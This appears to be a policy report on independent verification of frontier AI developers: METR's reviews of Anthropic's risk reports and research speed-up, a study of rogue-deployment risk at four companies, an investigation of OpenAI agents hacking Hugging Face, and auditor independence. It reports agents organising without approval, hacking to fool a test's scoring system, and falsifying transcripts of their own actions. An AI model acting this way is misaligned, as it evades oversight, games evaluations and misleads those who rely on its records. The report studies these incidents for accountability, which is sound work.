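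| | Research speed at Anthropic | Agents at four companies | Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 12 August to 29 October | 16 February to 16 March | Six days between 29 July and 16 August |
| Main evidence | Test scores of unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, about 15 interviews | METR's own tests of internal models, the models' reasoning, information from the companies | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work |
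| Redactions that mattered to the conclusions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | None, except where METR noted them | None, except where the investigators noted them |

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers February to July, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Some of its contents were unflattering to Anthropic, which raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filtering for chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed at the time.

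Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI, as "low", but with less confidence than before. Its models had reached the top of its best tests, so those tests could no longer measure further improvement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products. Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

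The factor of 2 comes from the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety framework. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet this threshold, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from more computing power or other inputs.

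Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

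Anthropic's public statement was true according to the company's best estimate, and a prosecutor would find little in it to object to. But a reader could easily have concluded that the company was comfortably below its threshold. METR calculated that a 2% error in the indicator would have been enough to put the company over.

In its review of this part of the report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning about the pace of improvement. A company can improve its models very quickly while the current ones are still unable to cause a catastrophe.

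Anthropic came close to the same view in early November. According to Cotra, it told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings the same week.

### Comparing two rates of progress

METR's own estimate came from a much longer assessment, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

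The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR measured how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, then divided the later rate by the earlier one.

Suppose a developer's best score rises from 100 to 130 over two years, or 15 points a year, and then from 130 to 159 in the following year, which is 29 points. Dividing 29 by 15 gives about 1.9. (The recent trend in METR's graph is also about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, by a reader who redrew it.)

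A ratio like this is sensitive to errors around the point where the two periods meet. If the middle score should have been 135, the earlier rate would be 17.5 points a year and the later rate 24, so the ratio would drop to about 1.4. The same kind of error can also affect a trend fitted to many models, though less than one drawn through three scores.

METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, the interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include. When METR varied its assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

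With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the scores understated what Anthropic's earlier models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

A ratio of 1.4 would leave Anthropic well short of its threshold, while 1.9 would put it roughly at it. METR's overall judgement of about two therefore relies on more than the benchmark scores, and Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence.

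Scores for unreleased models changed the number only a little. Anthropic had put it at about 1.7 in a document accompanying one of its public models, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The scores changed the interpretation more, because they make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and then returned to its old pace, as someone could from public models alone. However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well.

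METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them. The scores that strengthened the case are therefore Anthropic's own measurements.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this a judgement with substantial uncertainty.

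Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

Cotra, who did not take part in this assessment, offers a simple model that could reconcile a twelvefold gain for employees with a doubling for the company. In the model, the pace of discovery equals the square root of the product of researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If computing power does not change, labour must rise fourfold to double the pace and ninefold to triple it.

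Cotra estimates that to double overall progress, discoveries about how to train models would have to come two to three times as fast, because models also improve through larger training runs, which are not growing any faster than before. That implies four to nine times as much effective labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so she estimates that doubling progress today would take perhaps ten times as much. Her estimate is close to the poll result, but METR treated the poll, in which employees voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on a model she calls very simple.

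A rival explanation is that Anthropic may have made the same improvement in training that OpenAI made a year or so earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled that year, when it introduced models trained to reason before answering. Few people credited AI agents with that speedup, as agents could not yet do much research. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and public scores show the change.

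METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with this. The disagreement is over why progress was still so fast in October 2026. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions, so readers can't see its full answer to the objection. Its forecast has the same problem. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

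Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Rogue agents at four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR considered whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

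It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR also documented dozens of incidents in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

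The evidence for means was the strongest, because METR could test the models itself. It could look for signs of motive in the models' written reasoning. To assess opportunity, it relied far more on the companies' accounts of how they used and monitored their agents. For Anthropic, METR could also draw on a separate red-teaming exercise inside the company.

METR also relied on the companies to report how fast their models were improving and to choose which model to share. Each was supposed to share its most capable one. Halden's level 1 auditors likewise assumed they had been given the company's most capable model, and missed the stronger model in another part of the company.

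The rules of the exercise also let a company withdraw without the public finding out, at any point until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report before asking for that approval, so a company that disliked its report could leave. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether any others dropped out.

METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed a number of supporting details that did not meet this test. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer or regulator could not use the report to tell which had the weakest controls.

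The hack of Hugging Face in July partly confirmed METR's warning. OpenAI's staff knew the agents were running, because they had launched them for a test. But hundreds of the agents organised themselves for a purpose nobody had approved, and they kept going for days.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three investigators to its offices to examine the hack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their inquiry, which took three visits.

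They first visited at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back in early August so they could clarify how it had put together the records they were reading and run more experiments. After they pointed out that the records were still incomplete, OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts for a third visit in mid-August.

The extra visits improved the results. For example, the investigators had thought a word in many of the messages referred to a project phase. On the third visit, they learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had done much of the organising.

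OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The public must still rely largely on OpenAI to know whether its response was adequate.

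Within those limits, the investigators added a good deal to what OpenAI had disclosed. They found that roughly 700 of the about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages had joined the attack. OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. The difference matters for prevention because a company worried only about stolen answers might neglect to protect the scoring system.

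OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company found that the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed a similar sequence, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both accounts use OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

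OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It let the investigators quote 30 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. This worked fairly well, because readers can judge at least some of the evidence on motive themselves. Readers have no comparable sample of the evidence behind METR's figure of 80% for Anthropic.

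### Using AI to do the checking

The investigators could not have read all the records themselves. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, and three people working eight-hour days for six days have only 144. The investigators also had 1,300 very long transcripts to read. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

Some errors were easy to handle. When the AI readers struggled to distinguish two kinds of cheating, the investigators combined the categories and accepted a less detailed result. Mistakes that nobody notices, such as a reader passing over an important message, are harder to deal with.

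People can limit this danger by checking a random sample. Suppose the investigators had carefully read 50 of the 1,300 transcripts, chosen at random, and agreed with the AI reader about every one. They could then be 95% confident that it was wrong about less than about 6% of the transcripts. The AI reader could still have made more than 70 mistakes, and one of them might concern the transcript that explained how the attack began.

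Estimates from small samples are also imprecise. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents (30%) had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent, but the true share could easily be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The agents had tried to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications. All the examples they found were small. The true share could be higher, because the most convincing falsifications would be the hardest to detect.

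The AI reader was also a version of an OpenAI model that had taken part in the hack, so it might treat the agents' behaviour as unremarkable or even conceal it. A model from another developer would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would then have to let a rival's system read its agents' raw reasoning, which it considered so sensitive that it let the public see only 30 extracts. Investigators could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers, if they could find one good enough.

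METR also uses AI in its other work, and spent most of the free credits it received from Anthropic on data analysis. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a figure published by Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents had increased the output of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, output had more than doubled under every model Kwa tried. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

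Kwa's use of AI is less worrying than the OpenAI inquiry's, because anyone can repeat Kwa's calculation from public numbers, while nobody outside the company can repeat the inquiry's reading of 1,300 confidential transcripts. The use of AI is therefore riskiest in investigations of large amounts of confidential material, which also need it most.

### What METR's access added

None of the three investigations caught a company lying outright. The clearest error METR found was in an earlier, more modest review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had surveyed employees about whether its model could automate research, and METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the risk.

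METR wrote that, from the report's evidence alone, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic agreed to changes, but METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

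METR found no lies, but the companies it checked had agreed to be checked, and a company planning to deceive the public would be unlikely to invite it in. The result is therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The errors METR found were mostly of emphasis, such as writing "less than two" for a figure of 1.97, or giving a simple motive when the real one was more complicated. Such errors are easy to make in good faith and hard for an outsider to spot.

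METR's new estimates are valuable even where they confirm what companies had already suggested. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's findings as Anthropic prepared to go public. A company in that position might exaggerate how fast its technology is improving, so sceptics had reason to discount its claims. The result did not surprise Mowshowitz, who notes, however, that Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

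The public still has to take much of this on trust. Someone who doubts METR's estimate for Anthropic can redraw the graph, as dprkay did, but can't examine the evidence that led METR to go beyond it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not done so for the August report.

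## Whether auditors who depend on developers can be independent

Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence, so METR asked the public to trust its judgement about the company. How much the public should trust an auditor's judgement depends partly on what the auditor would lose by displeasing the company it audits.

An auditor that criticizes a developer could lose the fees or free computing credits the developer provides. It could also lose access, since the developer might refuse to let it in the next year. Its staff could lose friends at the company or the chance of a job there. A rule against one of these pressures often does not address the others. For example, an auditor that refuses every fee may still soften a report to keep its access.

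Nobody has measured how much such pressures bias AI evaluations. The best evidence comes from pollution control in India, where economists changed auditors' incentives at randomly chosen factories and tested whether the auditors reported more truthfully.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the category studied chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. The regulator could close a plant that broke the limits.

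Regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some plants said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

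- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

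Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked more believable than readings far below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

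About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants, so an honest report put them at the greatest risk.

Because the trial tested the four changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed, though other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still have attracted more clients. The old system failed even though it already had certification, rotation and severe penalties.

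### What AI auditing could copy

Without any new science, a public body could assign auditors to frontier developers at random and pay the auditors from a common fund. Illinois and the White House Accord, however, let developers choose their own auditors.

Repeat checks would work for some claims. A second team could rerun a test on the same version of a model, or check again whether Halden's safety committee saw the results before a release. The second team would need the same access as the first, and Halden should not know in advance which findings that team would check.

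An accuracy bonus is harder to copy. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will escape human control in a comparable way. If auditors earned more for agreeing with a second team about such questions, they would have a reason to guess that team's opinion instead of giving their own. The bonus would suit test scores and records of conduct, but not overall judgements of risk.

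The small number of companies also makes independence harder. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants, so a firm that offended one plant lost little. Suppose there were six frontier developers and five qualified auditors. Random assignment would still stop Halden from choosing the most lenient auditor, but an auditor would lose a sixth of its possible clients if Halden became hostile to it.

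A random draw could also assign cybersecurity specialists to judge a biological risk, or pick an auditor with ties to a rival. Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the AEF-1 standard for evaluators forbids control by the company being evaluated but does not expressly forbid control by its competitor. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire only to disclose it. A public body could draw from a list of auditors qualified for each task and remove those with conflicts, but this might leave only one auditor.

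### Enron and the reforms that followed

Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, depended on it in several ways. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Some of its auditors had permanent offices at Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

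Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without it. But the partners in charge of the account had much more to lose. An audit firm's size is therefore poor evidence of its independence.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the client's board, and made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years. Audit staff had to wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

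Under the act, companies still hire and pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it. Writing in 2013, the economists knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some countries used to stop the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in America, so researchers could compare auditors open to inspection with those that were not. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but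 it agrees with the result in Gujarat.

Financial auditing still has large problems two decades after Congress reformed it. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined, up from 34% in 2021. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. These rates are high, even though inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits and a poor audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

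Inspectors can also lose their independence from the firms they inspect. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential lists of the audits his former colleagues planned to examine. KPMG staff used such information to revisit their work before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty, partly for this. A body that repeats AI audits would need to protect its plans as carefully as the auditors protect developers' confidential information.

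### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A dispute about FrontierMath, the mathematics test, shows how a secret payment can damage trust even if it does not change the result. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI, which had developed the test, disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said the contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for transparency. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

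When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and measured a score of about 10%. OpenAI's earlier score could still be accurate, because OpenAI may have used more computing power, the two tests covered different sets of problems, and the released model was a different version from the one announced in December.

Epoch AI published a much lower score for its funder's product, so the funding did not stop it from reporting an unfavorable result. But many readers could not judge the December announcement properly because they still thought FrontierMath was an independent test. If a contract forbids an evaluator to name its funder, the evaluation should not count as independent evidence, however honest the evaluator is.

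### Who pays AI evaluators

Three of the best-known evaluators have chosen different ways to fund themselves. METR relies on donations. It says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Even with these limits, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

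Apollo Research asks the companies it works for to pay a market rate, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a working industry should pay evaluators fairly. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it.

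Transluce allows itself to take money from developers and their employees if it discloses how much. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from the companies and, when it last updated the policy, had done no paid evaluations.

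METR's rule removes the most direct pressure. Apollo charges fixed fees, so it earns no more for a favourable answer, but it could still lose the next contract over a critical report. Transluce's donors cannot control its findings, though losing 38% of its revenue would hurt. A donor whose wealth is in a developer's shares would also prefer good news about that developer. Because Transluce publishes the figures, readers can take this into account.

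Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture creates a plainer conflict. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to test its newest models and safeguards from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so it is a customer, contractor and evaluator at once. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source exists yet.

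That candid admission is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later statement, in October, that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but size does not guarantee independence, since Andersen could have survived without Enron's fees and still failed as its auditor.

### Free credits and shared funders

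METR accepts free tokens, the credits that pay for using a model. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that tokens are worth money and are the main product developers sell. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges flatly concludes that it is not.

The objection is partly right. When a developer covers the computing costs of testing its own model, the evaluator makes no profit. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which is closer to a donation because it saves METR money it would otherwise have to raise. METR could publish the value of the tokens it receives from each company and how much of that goes toward evaluating the company's models. With $71 million in commitments, it could probably also afford to buy the tokens it uses for other work.

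Gyges also traces METR's funding through several organisations. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

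In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds similar connections across the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of 12 organisations behind AEF-1. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about these connections if the companies were BP and Shell.

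Neither critic shows that a donor asked for a gentler report, but the connections make agreement between evaluators weaker evidence. If two organisations with the same backers and former colleagues reach the same conclusion, both may have missed the same problem. A second opinion from a university or an insurer would be more informative.

### What METR gave up for access

An evaluator with its own money still needs a developer to give it access. METR has been unusually frank about how this dependence affected its Frontier Risk Report on four developers. It wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions.

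The biggest concession was letting companies leave silently. If six companies had joined and the two with the weakest controls had left, the public would have read a report on only the other four and might have assumed it represented the industry. METR could fix this without extra access by naming the participants on the first day.

METR also set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. Careful authors drop weak claims, so this would be harmless if METR had applied the same standard to flattering ones, but readers can't tell whether it did.

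The pilot also had protections. Unlike in some of METR's earlier work, the companies had no right to approve the final report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR stood by its conclusions but said that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Gyges's third objection is that METR's access at Anthropic has the same weakness, because the company can end it. Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. Gyges considers this less serious than METR's personal and financial ties, and also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people can keep track of a company with thousands of employees. However, access is the problem METR can do least about on its own. It can turn down tokens and keep conflicted staff off an assessment, but only Anthropic or a legislature can guarantee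 that it may return.

METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It publicly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. Only two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, it said the company had plausibly crossed its warning threshold. It has also published weaknesses that its staff found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

An evaluator that says whatever its hosts want would not have done these things. But METR has not yet lost access over them, so nobody knows how it would behave if a finding were likely to end its access. Anthropic has publicly promised access, which makes it harder to retaliate, and removing METR after a critical report would look terrible, but this protects METR only as long as people are paying attention.

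### Friends and future employers

An evaluator embedded in a company gets better evidence, but its staff also become closer to the people they are judging. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk would end up at the company's Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

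Many evaluators know the people they evaluate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside, and suggests that it pay an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would cost little compared with the trust METR could gain.

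Marriages can also create conflicts of interest. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That timing addresses the formal conflict, but an outsider may still wonder whether the appointment was under discussion before the investigation ended.

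An evaluator's future job with a developer is harder to detect than a past one. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation team currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. According to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures, one person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer to the checklist question was still "No". METR went beyond the standard by disclosing the talks, but did so only after the person had helped assess a possible employer.

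The checklist also does not cover recent jobs. One contributor to the Frontier Risk Report had left OpenAI for METR the year before. Scientific journals commonly ask about such ties, and *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluate their models. They have a point, since an investigator who has never worked with a large training run may not know which records to ask for. This justifies hiring former employees, but it does not require letting them assess their old team, or letting anyone assess a company that is considering hiring them.

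METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a sensible test. Staff should write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. Job talks with the company under assessment would surely fail that test, but it is a problem that METR applies the test to itself.

### Which remedy removes which dependence

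| Remedy | Fees and credits | Continued access | Social ties | Future jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool funded by a levy on developers | Removes both, if the pool also buys computing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Assignment by a public body | Stops developers from rewarding leniency with repeat business | Helps only if developers must admit the chosen auditor | Can screen out close ties | Can screen out pending offers |
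| Rotation | Limits the value of pleasing one client | Shortens the relationship an auditor has to protect | Limits how close people become | Little effect, and an auditor whose term is ending may be looking for work |
| Disclosure of terms | Reveals the pressure | Reveals limits and refusals | Reveals ties that staff declare | Reveals offers that staff declare |
| Right of access that developers cannot withdraw | No effect | Removes most of the pressure | No effect | No effect |

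A levy would be affordable. Suppose a government charged ten developers for one thorough audit each, at $1 million per audit, the low end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues. Repeating a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, would bring the total to about $12 million. If they split this equally, each developer would pay $1.2 million, or 0.24% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. A levy based on revenue would charge smaller developers less. Listed companies in the United States already pay a compulsory fee to support the PCAOB, but that fee funds inspections of the auditors, and each company still pays for its own audit.

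Paying auditors from a pool does not make them independent if developers still choose them. Halden could still pick the auditor that had been most lenient with its rivals, and auditors would still compete to be lenient. The body that runs the pool should therefore assign the auditors too. A government might then use political influence to send the harshest auditor to a company it disliked. Drawing auditors at random from a published list, as in Gujarat, would prevent most such interference.

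Of the five remedies, rotation is currently the weakest for AI. An audit firm in its first year at a developer has to learn how the company's systems work, and there are few firms to replace it. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from lying, because they still needed someone to hire them. Rotating individuals is more practical than rotating firms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors, who work at power plants every day, to seven years at one site. Frontier developers change so quickly that an embedded evaluator might need to move after one or two years.

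A right of access has to come from law or from a contract that the developer cannot end early. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers such a right for the largest developers. The right would protect an evaluator who already had access, but would do little for one who feared not being hired again. Combined with assignment and a common fund, it would remove most of the pressure that METR described in its pilot. Until lawmakers act, a developer could approximate this right by signing a three-year agreement that the developer could end only for a security breach, with an outside arbitrator deciding whether one had occurred.

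An evaluator may still hope to work at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. California's AB 1405 restricts such moves only during the audit. A longer ban might deter some of the best people from becoming evaluators, because developers pay far more than non-profits. The common fund could pay evaluators' salaries while they waited, and the expense would be well worth it to keep audits credible.

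## Whether whistleblower protections produce evidence

An employee who sees a danger has much the same incentive to keep quiet as an auditor who hopes to be hired again. Lawmakers protect whistleblowers to weaken that incentive. The protections help with verification only if they lead more employees to speak up, and if what those employees say is true and useful. AI companies' record is too short to settle either point, so most of the evidence comes from cases of corporate fraud.

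### Who exposes corporate fraud

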